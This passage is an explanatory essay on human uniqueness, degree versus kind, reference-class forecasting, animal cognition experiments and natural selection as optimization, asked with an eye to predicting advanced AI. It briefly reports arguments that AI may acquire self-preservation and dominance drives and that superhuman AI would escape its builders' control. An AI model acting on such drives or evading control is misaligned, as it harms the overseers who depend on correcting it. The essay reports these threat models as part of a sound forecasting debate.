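# Is the human species unique in kind, and can the past guide predictions about new kinds of mind?

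## What does it mean to call humans unique in kind, and why does it matter for predictions?

Human uniqueness is the thesis that people have some power that no other creature, or even no other natural process, has. Aristotle thought that speech set humans apart from the animals, and for most of its history the debate concerned dignity, rights and the soul. More recently, the thesis has also entered arguments about the future. Some writers argue that nothing else is similar enough to human thought for the past to show what happens when a new and more capable kind of mind appears. Others reply that human minds differ from other systems only in degree, or that some historical patterns hold across events that look nothing alike.

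AI has made the dispute pressing. In late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Anyone trying to predict what comes next will look for an earlier case to learn from, but there may not be one. This raises three separate questions: whether humans are unique in kind, whether that uniqueness would rule out comparison with the past, and what a forecaster should do if it does.

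### Degree and kind

A bicycle with twenty-one gears differs in degree from one with three, because it has more of something they both have. A motorcycle differs in kind from both, because it has an engine and they have none.

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler drew the line in the same place in a 1970s essay responding to reports that chimpanzees were learning to use signs as words. In *The Confusion of the Animalists*, Adler (2005) wrote that chimpanzees and people differ in degree if both use such signs and people simply know far more of them. They differ in kind if people have a power that other animals do not have "in the slightest degree". He proposed conceptual thought, the ability to think about things nobody can perceive, such as justice or infinity. Charles Darwin had taken the opposite view, writing that the difference in mind "certainly is one of degree and not of kind" (quoted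 in HuffPost's *Humans vs. Other Animals*).

The causes of behavior matter most for forecasting, so the definitions should be slightly more precise. Two systems differ in degree when they share a mechanism and one has more of it or uses it better. They differ in kind when one has a mechanism or capacity that the other lacks altogether.

Murphy (2026), discussing James Trefil's book *Are We Unique*, points out that every species has at least one feature of its own, and Trefil himself mentions the Venus flytrap and the sonar of bats. Whether a feature counts as unique depends largely on how it is described. Most mammals share the elephant's trunk if it is described as a nose with nostrils, and tapirs share it if it is described as a long flexible snout, but only elephants have it if the description is detailed enough. Anyone claiming uniqueness therefore has to name the feature and the things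 being compared, and show that the feature bears on the prediction. For example, a motorcycle's engine makes the record of bicycles useless for predicting how fast it will climb a hill, but bicycles are still a good guide to what broken glass will do to its tires.

Adler conceded that apes make tools, that honeybees make statements by dancing and that trained chimpanzees form sentences of a sort. But he thought that only humans make tools for remote but foreseeable occasions, and that only humans use words for things beyond perception. Narrowing the claim that humans are unique in this way makes it easier to defend but harder to use in a forecast, since the narrower feature may have little to do with the outcome being predicted.

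A difference in kind is also hard to establish because it requires a capacity to be totally absent. Pigeon experiments reviewed in Colombo and Scarf (2020), *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, show how claims of absence can go wrong. In these experiments, a bird sees a sample shape or color and must peck whichever of two others matches it. Because a bird can succeed by memorizing every display, the experimenters also test it with shapes or colors it has never seen. In early experiments, pigeons mostly failed this test while monkeys and chimpanzees passed, which suggested that pigeons had no concept of sameness. Later experimenters made the birds peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared, and trained them on three stimuli instead of two, which raised the number of displays to memorize from four to twelve. Pigeons trained this way handled new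 stimuli as well as monkeys did. Colombo and Scarf leave humans out of their comparison, so the result isn't evidence against any particular human power. It does mean that a failed test is weak evidence of a missing capacity until someone has varied the test.

### Three things people compare

Adler and Darwin were comparing humans with other animals. That is a question about species, and psychologists can run experiments on it.

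A wider comparison is between human thought and every other kind of information processing, meaning the storing, transforming and use of information by any physical system. A cell does this when it copies its DNA, and so does a thermostat. Natural selection is the most interesting comparison because it also produces designs. Both thought and natural selection are optimization processes, which means they find rare, effective arrangements in a large space of possibilities. Dumping a box of bicycle parts on the floor will never produce a bicycle, however many times it is repeated, but a mechanic can assemble one in an afternoon. Natural selection assembled the bat over millions of years.

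The remaining comparison is between the arrival of human minds and other events, such as the origin of life, the beginning of farming or the industrial revolution. The points of comparison are how fast each change came and what followed from it.

Settling one of these comparisons does not settle the others. Suppose Darwin was right and apes have a lesser version of every human mental power. The arrival of humans could still be unparalleled if a small addition to an ape's brain carried it over some threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this possibility in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue about the first humans. One character suggests that a single missing gear might make the difference between walking and flying. Humans might also differ in kind from apes even though their arrival fits a pattern that later changes repeated.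 The economist Robin Hanson treats their arrival roughly this way in his long debate with Yudkowsky.

### The vocabulary of prediction

Suppose a builder lists the jobs needed for a new kitchen, adds up the days and promises to finish in six weeks. Her estimate is an inside view, a prediction based on reasoning about the causes at work in the particular case. Her client ignores the plan, asks how the last forty kitchens of that size turned out, and learns that thirty ran late. Those forty kitchens are the reference class, the past cases that the client treats as similar to this one. Thirty in forty is the base rate, or how often the outcome occurred within the class. The client concludes that this kitchen will probably run late too. That conclusion is an outside view, a prediction based on the record of similar cases rather than the details of this one.

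The arithmetic is easy once somebody has chosen the reference class. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting, stresses that this choice depends on a prior idea of what counts as similar. The client could have looked at kitchens by the same builder, or kitchens in old houses, and got a different number.

People have also stretched the term "outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, found colleagues using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting whatever sounds weird. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which rest on fewer cases and looser resemblances. Most proposed precedents for advanced AI are analogies in this sense. Hanson's list of earlier leaps in growth has about four entries, too few to yield a usable frequency as forty kitchens do. Kokotajlo also quotes someone who claimed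 that forecasters have only the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). He thinks this is backwards, since a record of many past takeoffs is what would make the outside view effective.

An abstraction is a description that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest, so that different things can be grouped together. Hanson (2008) illustrates this with a hammer in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. Its weight and volume matter to someone packing a toolkit, while its color and texture matter to someone decorating a wall. The decorator can fairly compare the hammer to a mask of similar color and texture, but that comparison doesn't help the person packing the toolkit. On this account, whether two things are similar depends on the purpose of the comparison.

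### The argument from uniqueness

With these terms in place, the central argument is short:

1. Human thought differs in kind from every other process in nature.
2. Prediction by analogy needs past cases with causes similar to those at work in the new case.
3. So the past is a poor guide to new kinds of mind.

The nearest source for this idea is *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which imitates a Platonic dialogue. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates reasons that sleeping comes from waking and waking from sleeping, so the living must likewise come from the dead, and souls must survive in the underworld. Yudkowsky's objector asks why life should resemble sleep any more than it resembles a candle, which burns out and stays out. Surface resemblance can't settle which comparison is right. The objector then says that something must happen inside a person who thinks, but there may be no other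 process in nature similar enough to predict it from.

"Need not be" is weaker than the first step of the argument, which is that there is no such process. The remark is hard to fault as a warning against assuming that a good precedent must exist somewhere. But concluding that there is no such process requires evidence about thought and about the processes that might resemble it.

Ordinary experience supports the requirement for similar causes. People can predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping from when they finished last year, because the task hardly changes, but they wouldn't use that date to predict when they will finish writing a textbook. Researchers apply the same test to AI without appealing to human uniqueness. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them drives for self-preservation and dominance, as it did with animals. *The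 Selfish Machine* disputes the comparison, arguing that people steer the development of AI with foresight, which makes it closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild.

Hanson would accept that causes matter, but he would say that two very different events can share the features that drive the outcome, and that a good abstraction picks those features out. Yudkowsky answers that the grouping itself needs defending, because to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Both are partly right. A precedent doesn't have to resemble the new case in detail, but someone has to give a causal reason for thinking that the features in their shared label are the ones that drive the outcome.

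The argument also has a gap, because its first step is about human thought and its conclusion is about new minds. If a future AI thinks much as people do, then people are a past case with similar causes, and the whole record of human conduct is evidence about what the AI will do. If it thinks quite differently, that record may well be a poor guide, but because of the AI's novelty rather than human uniqueness.

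A difference in degree can also spoil a forecast. Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has depended on engineers who think at human speed. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what would happen if engineers thought a million times faster. He answers that progress ought to speed up, but declines to say by how much. Faster engineers would differ from today's only in degree, but they would still break the trend because it depended on human speed.

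Even if the whole argument succeeds, it counts only against predicting a new mind from its overall resemblance to earlier things, not against predicting it from its parts. Engineers calculated the path of the first Moon rocket before any such rocket had flown because they knew how its parts behaved. Yudkowsky recommends a similar approach to new minds, but cautions that where people understand the parts poorly, they can expect only loose, qualitative conclusions.

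### One premise, two opposite conclusions

People have used human uniqueness as a reason to expect little from machines. René Descartes gave a classic version of this reasoning in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. It might also do some things better than people, he thought, but it would fail at others, because reason is a universal instrument and a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each task. Adler's later writing supplies a premise for the same inference. In *Intellect* (reissued in 2022), he wrote that humans differ "radically in kind" from other animals because they alone possess an intellect.

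The difference in kind between humans and animals does not by itself show that machines cannot have the power that sets humans apart. Adler's evidence compares humans with animals, and an artifact might still have a power that no animal has. Adding that only humans have ever had the power does not help, because nothing on Earth had it before the first humans, and they appeared anyway. To exclude machines, one has to say what the power depends on and why no machine could have that.

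Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Surprised by Brains*, two observers who have watched the universe from its beginning without ever encountering an intelligence argue about the first humans. The skeptic notes that animal brains have achieved little in hundreds of millions of years, and assumes the claim is that brains might work perhaps 50 percent faster than natural selection. The believer, trying to be bold, predicts that a billion years later, brains will take as little as a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts. Both vastly underestimate what brains went on to do. Yudkowsky suggests that if an unprecedented change has happened once, lack of precedent is a poor reason to dismiss the next one.

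Yudkowsky and Nate Soares open their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a chapter called "Humanity's Special Power". According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*, the chapter also covers whether machines can become smarter than people. The book therefore begins its case for alarm with a special human power. Its thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

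In the discussion under the parable of the two observers, Yudkowsky wrote that its main point was to counter the habit of rejecting ideas because they sound absurd. One reader replied that the parable shows radical change is possible but doesn't make it probable. That seems correct, since one unforeseen leap doesn't show how often such leaps occur. The parable also relies on a precedent. When the skeptic complains that nothing like this has ever happened, the believer points to the first replicator, the earliest molecule or set of chemicals that made copies of itself. Yudkowsky, who distrusts analogies between unlike events, doesn't put much weight on this one. He told Hanson that he would compare self-improving AI with the dawn of life only to judge how large an event it might be, and would not extrapolate from one to the other.

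## Do human minds differ from animal minds in degree or in kind?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin called the difference between the lowest human mind and the highest animal mind immense, and imagined an ape conceding that it could not solve a mathematical problem or reflect on God. He still considered it a difference of degree, partly because, he argued, the gap in mental powers between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the one between an ape and a person, yet countless intermediate creatures fill it.

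No living species is intermediate between apes and people. The species that were died out, so a sharp break between human and animal minds today is compatible with evolution in small steps. *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin’s-Mistake Debate* separates Darwin's claim that human and animal powers are continuous from his claim that natural selection could not have produced the human mind without that continuity. A critic can deny the continuity and still believe that natural selection produced both human and animal minds.

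### Relations between relations

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. It argues that a difference in how people reason about relations underlies almost everything they do better than animals, from using tools to guessing what others believe.

Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds look nothing like dogs and nests look nothing like doghouses. They see a resemblance between two relations, which is an example of what Penn and colleagues call higher-order relational reasoning. Reading a map is another example, because the reader has to see that the marks on paper are arranged like the streets and buildings.

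To say what this ability requires, they compare minds with a physical symbol system, an idea from the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Such a system stores separate symbols, combines them into structures and applies rules that depend only on the structure. To represent "John loves Mary", it uses a symbol for loving with one slot for the lover and one for the beloved, and puts John in the first and Mary in the second. Swapping them gives "Mary loves John" without changing any of the pieces. Because the slots are independent of what fills them, the system can also follow completely general rules. If a relation R is transitive, then R(a,b) and R(b,c) imply R(a,c), whether R means "taller than" or "older than" and whoever a, b and c are.

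Penn and colleagues think that human brains only approximate such a system, and that animal brains do so much less well and in some respects not at all. They accept that scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and that a monkey that can represent one companion as dominating another can also represent the reverse. But on their account, animals sort things by observable features and never by role. An ape may recognize mothers by their sex and how they treat their young, but it would not see that "mother of" and "father of" are similar relations.

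### Simpler explanations for animal success

One objection is that animals pass tests of this ability. In the relational match-to-sample task, a harder version of the matching test that pigeons eventually passed, the sample is a pair of items. If the sample is AA, the correct choice is BB and the wrong one is CD. If the sample is EF, the correct choice is GH and the wrong one is JJ. The correct pair shares no item with the sample, so the animal seems to have to match sameness with sameness. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed with displays of more items.

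Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one with a similar amount of variety. A standard measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of items in the display that are of type i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, and sixteen different icons have 4 bits. Two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0. An animal that relies on variety should therefore do worse on smaller displays only if the icons differ, because two identical icons still have an entropy of 0.

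An experiment on two baboons and two people found this pattern. When the experimenters cut the sample from sixteen icons to two, the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as before on the "same" trials. The people's scores hardly changed. Two baboons are a small sample, but the result is more informative than an ordinary failure because the shortcut explains why they failed only the "different" trials. Passing with two icons wouldn't rule out the shortcut, because an animal sensitive enough to variety could still use it.

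A chimpanzee named Sarah seemed to go further by completing analogies between shapes. If a large blue triangle went with a small blue triangle, for example, then a large yellow crescent went with a small yellow crescent. Later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed, so she treated a change of color and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading. Sarah also judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, but Penn and colleagues discount this because nobody had replicated the result in the following quarter-century.

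Penn and colleagues make a similar argument about physical causes. In the trap-tube test, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a clear tube without letting it drop into a hole. One of four capuchin monkeys learned to do this, after about 90 trials. When the experimenters turned the tube so that the hole faced upward and could no longer trap anything, the monkey kept avoiding it. Three of seven chimpanzees learned the original task, and they too kept avoiding the hole when it was harmless. Three-year-old children solve the original task within a few trials. Penn and colleagues conclude that the animals had learned to avoid a visible feature and did not understand why food falls. They may be right, but an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole, so the habit is weak evidence of what it understands.

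Penn and colleagues think language explains only part of the difference between human and animal minds. They cite a man with brain damage who could no longer produce or understand sentences and had lost words such as "belief". He still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's beliefs. They also note that decades of training with symbols had not taught any animal a human grammar. They infer that people must already differ from animals in some way that lets them learn language.

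### Young children fail too

The journal published the article together with commentaries, several of which used studies of children to question the break between human and animal minds. In one test, an experimenter hides a toy in a scale model of a room, and the child has to find a matching toy in the real room. Elizabeth Hallinan and Valerie Kuhlmeier point out that children under three have trouble with this. Three-year-olds succeed if the hiding places all look different, but fail if they look identical and differ only in position. Children can do the harder version by about five.

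Chimpanzees do about as well as the three-year-olds. Six of seven found a hidden can of soda more often than chance when the hiding places looked different, and two of seven did so when the places differed only in position. By the standard that Penn and colleagues apply to apes, a three-year-old would also lack the distinctively human ability. Hallinan and Kuhlmeier infer that relational understanding lies on a continuum, and that children progress further along it than apes. Someone who thinks the difference is one of kind could answer that children acquire a new system at about four or five and chimpanzees never do. Even so, the children's results show that someone with a human brain can fail one of these tests.

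Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie found that three-year-olds choose at random in the relational matching task when the displays are pairs. They do far better if the experimenter gives the pairs a name, such as "double", and even a made-up word helps. Gentner and Christie also point to an experiment in which the four chimpanzees that had learned symbols passed and the one that hadn't failed. In their view, people are born with the potential for relational thought but need language and culture to develop it. The man who had lost his grammar doesn't contradict this, because he had learned his concepts before the damage. But symbols can't be necessary for passing the test, since the three orangutans and the gorilla passed without symbol training.

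Other critics doubted that the comparisons were fair. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton knew of no test that adult humans and animals had taken under exactly the same conditions, because people get spoken instructions. They also disputed the treatment of their own experiments with scrub-jays. These birds hide food, and some of them move it later if another bird was watching. Only birds that had stolen food did this. Birds that had watched others hide food, but had no chance to steal it, left their own where it was. Emery and Clayton think the thieves were projecting their own experience onto the watcher. Penn and colleagues think a rule such as "move food that a competitor has looked at" would explain the behavior, but this leaves the further question of why only thieves follow the rule.

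Louis Herman and colleagues offered evidence from dolphins. They had taught four dolphins one sign for doing something in unison with a partner and another for doing anything they chose. When a pair received both signs together, the two dolphins performed the same self-chosen action in close synchrony. In a formal test, one pair produced 79 synchronized behaviors, 23 of them new. It is impressive that the dolphins combined two abstract instructions, but it is less clear that this requires the kind of general rule that Penn and colleagues have in mind.

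Some commentators who accepted the break complained that Penn and colleagues had not explained it. Derek Bickerton compared their account to that of the doctor in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive property". An explanation would have to identify what changed in our ancestors, and there are several candidates.

### More capacity

The simplest proposed difference is that people can hold and process more information than other animals. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that genetic changes increased this capacity overall, and with it the ability to share information among memory, attention and learning. They reject what Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* calls "silver bullet" theories, in which a single new ability, such as social reasoning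 or tool use, made human intelligence unique.

They also argue that differences in general capacity confound the evidence for such theories. A baboon that fails to match one pair with another may have no concept of a relation, or it may have the concept but be unable to keep both pairs in mind while it compares them. Both shortcomings lead to the same wrong answer, so researchers can't tell from the failure which one the baboon has.

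Brain anatomy gives this view partial support. In *The prefrontal cortex*, Levy (2023) reviews research on a region at the front of the brain that is involved in planning and self-control. In rhesus monkeys, this region already performs the basic operations, including working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and suppressing a response. Levy links the growth of the frontmost part in humans to a larger working memory, a greater ability to connect distant pieces of information and more abstraction. The continuity with monkeys is what one would expect under the capacity account. But the frontmost part grew much more than others, which suggests a more specific change than general enlargement.

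The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates how many neurons a brain has by dissolving its tissue into a uniform liquid, counting the cell nuclei in a sample and multiplying up. By her count, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. This is close to the number expected for a generic primate with a brain of that size, so she describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but fewer than 6 billion of them are in the cortex.

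These counts suggest that people didn't need a new type of brain to become so capable, but they don't show that more neurons were enough. Discover's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought* objects that some regions grew more than others and that a human brain is not simply an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Neuron counts also don't measure how neurons connect.

### Learning from other people

The main alternative is that people became clever by learning from one another. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities, and others were social, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger.

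| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33–36% |

If the children simply had more general capacity, they should have led on both kinds of task, but they clearly outperformed the chimpanzees only on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that social skills come first and serve as "a kind of 'bootstrap'" for the rest of human thinking. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024) quote this phrase with approval in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*. Allen Gardner, another of the commentators, objected that the experimenters were in full view and could have given hints unintentionally. Such hints would have to account for the children's advantage being confined to social tasks, although a child might well read a human partner more easily than an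 ape would. The children were also toddlers, so the result doesn't rule out a large difference in capacity that appears as the brain matures.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, gives culture an even larger role. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he attributes human brilliance to people sharing information within communities and across generations. On this view, most of what makes an engineer capable is knowledge passed down from others, which no individual could have invented. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy had earlier imagined a child who grew up alone on a desert island, and predicted that its cognitive skills would not differ very much from those of other great apes. Nobody can run this experiment, and Penn and colleagues disagree with the prediction.

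Archaeology offers indirect evidence. Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026), in *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, studied 260 objects from caves in southwestern Germany, many carved with rows of lines, dots and crosses. They compared the rows with the earliest protocuneiform, a system of marks on clay tablets that came before writing in Mesopotamia. Their software easily distinguished the carvings from modern writing but could not reliably distinguish them from tablets made around 3500 BC. The two sets of signs may have served different purposes. The carvings carried about as much information at the end of a roughly 10,000-year period as at the beginning.

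If people 40,000 years ago could already produce sequences this complex, the much later invention of writing probably didn't depend on a new biological ability. This supports Henrich's explanation of why modern people can do so much more than their ancestors, but it doesn't explain why humans began to accumulate culture on this scale and apes did not. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that accumulation isn't unique to people, since some animals also build on what earlier generations pass down. They think human culture is special because it is open-ended, while animal traditions reach limits. Their argument describes the human advantage more precisely, but we still need to explain what about human minds makes open-ended culture possible.

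### Recent experiments with apes

Since 2025, several experiments have narrowed the list of things that only people are known to do. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues recorded 700 calls from wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and noted more than 300 features of the situation for each one. They used these to estimate what the calls meant, and found four combinations whose meaning depended on their parts. In three, one call modified the meaning of the other, as "good" does in "good pianist", which means someone who plays the piano well, not a good person who plays the piano. Penn and colleagues had already allowed that animals combine mental representations, so the finding doesn't contradict them directly, but it does show such combinations in natural communication, without training.

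Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, also in 2025, asked whether chimpanzees weigh evidence. Chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda chose between two boxes, one of which contained food. A glimpse of the food was strong evidence, and a rattling sound was weaker. After choosing, the chimpanzees received a clue pointing to the other box and could switch. They switched more readily when the new clue was the stronger one. They also discounted a clue that the experimenters had undermined, for example by revealing that a stone could have made the rattle.

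This comes closer to what Penn and colleagues said animals cannot do, which is to reason from an effect back to a cause they can't see. But a stone in a box is only temporarily hidden, and they thought animals could learn about causes like that. They distinguished these from causes that nobody can ever see, such as gravity or a belief.

Pretending is a better test, because a pretend object doesn't exist. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, studied an ape that could respond to spoken English. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty transparent cups, then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent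 expected from guessing. He got no reward for correct answers in these trials, so he couldn't learn the right response as he went along.

To check whether he believed that the cup contained real juice, the experimenters offered him a choice between a cup of real juice and a cup they had only pretended to fill. He chose the real juice 77.8 percent of the time. They then repeated the first test with an imaginary grape, and he was right in 68.9 percent of trials.

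Daniel Povinelli, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, offered a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* Kanzi may just have noticed which cup the experimenter had not touched again. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), Juan Carlos Gómez suggested that Kanzi, who had learned to point at cups with something in them, may have picked the only cup that nobody had tipped out in case it held something he couldn't see. The choice between real and pretend juice rules out neither explanation. Experimenters could test Povinelli's explanation by mixing in trials where they pretend to fill only one cup, so that the cup they touched last is the correct answer.

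Michael Tomasello wanted to see Kanzi do the pretending himself, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Apes Play Pretend?* There are anecdotes of apes doing so. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* recounts how a young chimpanzee named Viki pulled an imaginary toy around by an imaginary rope and pretended that it had caught on the furniture. Kanzi died in March 2025, so any further experiments will need other apes, and suitable ones may be hard to find. In an earlier experiment with Kanzi, *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, researchers also began training four of his companions but gave up on all of them in the time available. Two never began pointing at people, and the other two made little progress in pointing at the person shown in a photograph. Apes that can't learn to answer by pointing may still be able to imagine juice that isn't there.

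### When more of the same becomes something new

The experiments have not settled the dispute, partly because the two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Penn and colleagues state in a footnote that all differences in biology are ultimately matters of degree, and they describe the human advantage as a difference in the degree to which brains approximate a symbol system. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that people can do things no other animal can. The two sides disagree about whether a large enough increase in capacity would produce those abilities by itself.

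In simple cases, a difference in degree can clearly produce a new kind of ability. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which nobody can recognize without remembering at least four items. An animal that can remember only three will never see the pattern, however long it trains. If its descendants can remember four, they have the same kind of memory with slightly more capacity, but they can do something their ancestor could not. Whether they differ from their ancestor in degree or in kind therefore depends on whether one compares mechanisms or abilities.

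In a 1968 book, Adler distinguished superficial differences in kind from radical ones, as Gordon Burghardt notes in his reply to Penn and colleagues. Ice differs superficially in kind from water, because the difference arises when a continuous change in temperature crosses a threshold. A radical difference, which Adler claimed for the human intellect, would require a wholly new factor. Burghardt thinks Penn and colleagues have shown at most a superficial difference, which would not refute Darwin's claim.

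They would probably accept that no immaterial factor is involved, but they doubt that brain growth alone was enough. Their evidence includes a computer model called LISA, which adds a system for binding roles to their fillers on top of a simpler neural network. Because it was hard to get the network to do this, they infer that evolution is unlikely to have produced the ability as a by-product of a bigger brain. That inference is weaker than it was in 2008, because neural networks have since become good at abstract reasoning, as their results in mathematics show. But these networks learned from enormous quantities of human writing, so they don't show what a larger ape brain would have achieved without it.

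The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a suggestion from Laland and Seed's *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (2021) that every human trait might exist in some other species, but only humans have them all. Memory, imitation and planning may be much more useful together than apart.

Experiments could help distinguish these views. If apes fail relational tests because they run out of memory, they should do better when they have less to remember, and human adults memorizing something else should start to make the same mistakes as apes. If apes have no way to represent roles, reducing the memory load should make little difference. The best current guess is that capacity explains a large part of the gap and that culture multiplied its effects. It is still unclear whether humans also needed a new mechanism.

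Even if they didn't, the change would have been hard to foresee. Someone who tested animals that could remember one, two or three items would find that none recognized ABAB and that those with better memories did no better than the others. From those scores, the tester would have no reason to expect animals that could remember four items to succeed.

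## Is thinking a different kind of process from natural selection?

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and venom without any thinking. If thinking is a faster version of the same process, the history of life may be some guide to what new minds will do, but it is a poorer guide if the two work by different means, no matter how clever apes turn out to be.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky complained about people who call both thinking and natural selection "evolutionary", writing that the two are "almost absolutely different in a number of important ways". The same essay describes how he came to see both as optimization processes, but he thought they find good designs differently. Selection has to play everything out in reality, whereas a mind can simulate what would happen.

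### The pace of natural selection

A beneficial gene spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses a standard formula to estimate how long this takes:

generations = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the size of the population and s is the gene's advantage. If carriers have 1.03 times as many children as everyone else, s is 0.03, and the gene takes about 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000. For a species with 25-year generations, that is about 19,000 years. A helpful mutation usually disappears by chance before it becomes common. Its probability of spreading is about 2s, or 6 percent in this case.

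Genes that depend on each other take even longer. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. If 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is only 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. So B usually can't spread until A is common, and selection won't make A common unless A is useful by itself. A programmer can write a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can design one part to fit another that doesn't exist yet.

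The formula somewhat understates the speed of selection, because it tracks a single gene and many genes can spread through a population at once. But the spread of other genes doesn't help B if A has to spread first.

### A hidden string of 100 bits

A puzzle helps show what a mind saves. Someone hides a string of 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1. A player can propose any string and learns how many of its bits are correct.

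A player who ignores the scores has 2¹⁰⁰ strings to try, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests per second, she would need about 20 trillion years on average, more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

Now suppose she imitates natural selection. She starts with a random string, which has about 50 wrong bits, changes one bit at random and keeps the change if the score rises. When k bits are wrong, her chance of picking one of them is k/100, so she needs an average of 100/k tests to fix one. Adding these up gives the total:

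100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1 ≈ 450

The last wrong bit alone takes 100 tests on average. In nature, a single copy can have several errors or none. If every bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping in each copy, more than a third of the copies have no changes and others have harmful ones, so the total number of tests rises to roughly a thousand.

A player who knows that each bit counts separately can do better. She tests a string of zeros, then flips the bits one at a time from left to right, keeping each flip that raises the score and undoing each one that lowers it. She never has to return to a bit, so she finishes in at most 101 tests. A cleverer player could use fewer tests by flipping several bits at once, but nobody could guarantee success with 15. Each score has 101 possible values, so 15 scores can distinguish at most 101¹⁵ strings, slightly fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings.

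All of these players end up with the same string, so they score equally on the measure Yudkowsky proposed in *Optimization* (2008), which is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well, expressed in bits. One in a million is about 20 bits, and one in 2¹⁰⁰ is 100 bits. A reader objected that exhaustive search usually scores best if one ignores the number of tests. Yudkowsky's essay deals with this by defining intelligence as *efficient* optimization, the result divided by the resources used. The player who reasons gets about one bit per test, and the one who imitates selection gets about a tenth of a bit.

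This advantage is smaller than one might expect from the phrase "almost absolutely different." Imitating selection beats blind enumeration by a factor of about 10²⁷, and reasoning beats selection by a factor of ten. But the puzzle is unusually easy for selection because every correct bit raises the score on its own. If two genes are useless apart, selection does not favor either one, while someone who understands what the genes do can combine them.

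Reasoning has no advantage if the scores have no structure. Suppose every string gets a random score, so that changing one bit can turn an excellent string into a terrible one. A player who tests one string then learns nothing about the others, so no player can beat blind search. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) cites the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

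The world has a great deal of structure. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky describes someone who knows how coniine, the poison in hemlock, acts on the junctions between nerves and muscles. That person can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates without having seen it happen. A character in *Surprised by Brains* says abstraction makes it possible to learn about parts of a search space that nobody has searched yet.

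### Thought as trial and error

The player who needed only 101 tests had to know that each bit counted separately, and someone must have learned that by trying things out. According to one influential view, all knowledge ultimately comes from trial and error.

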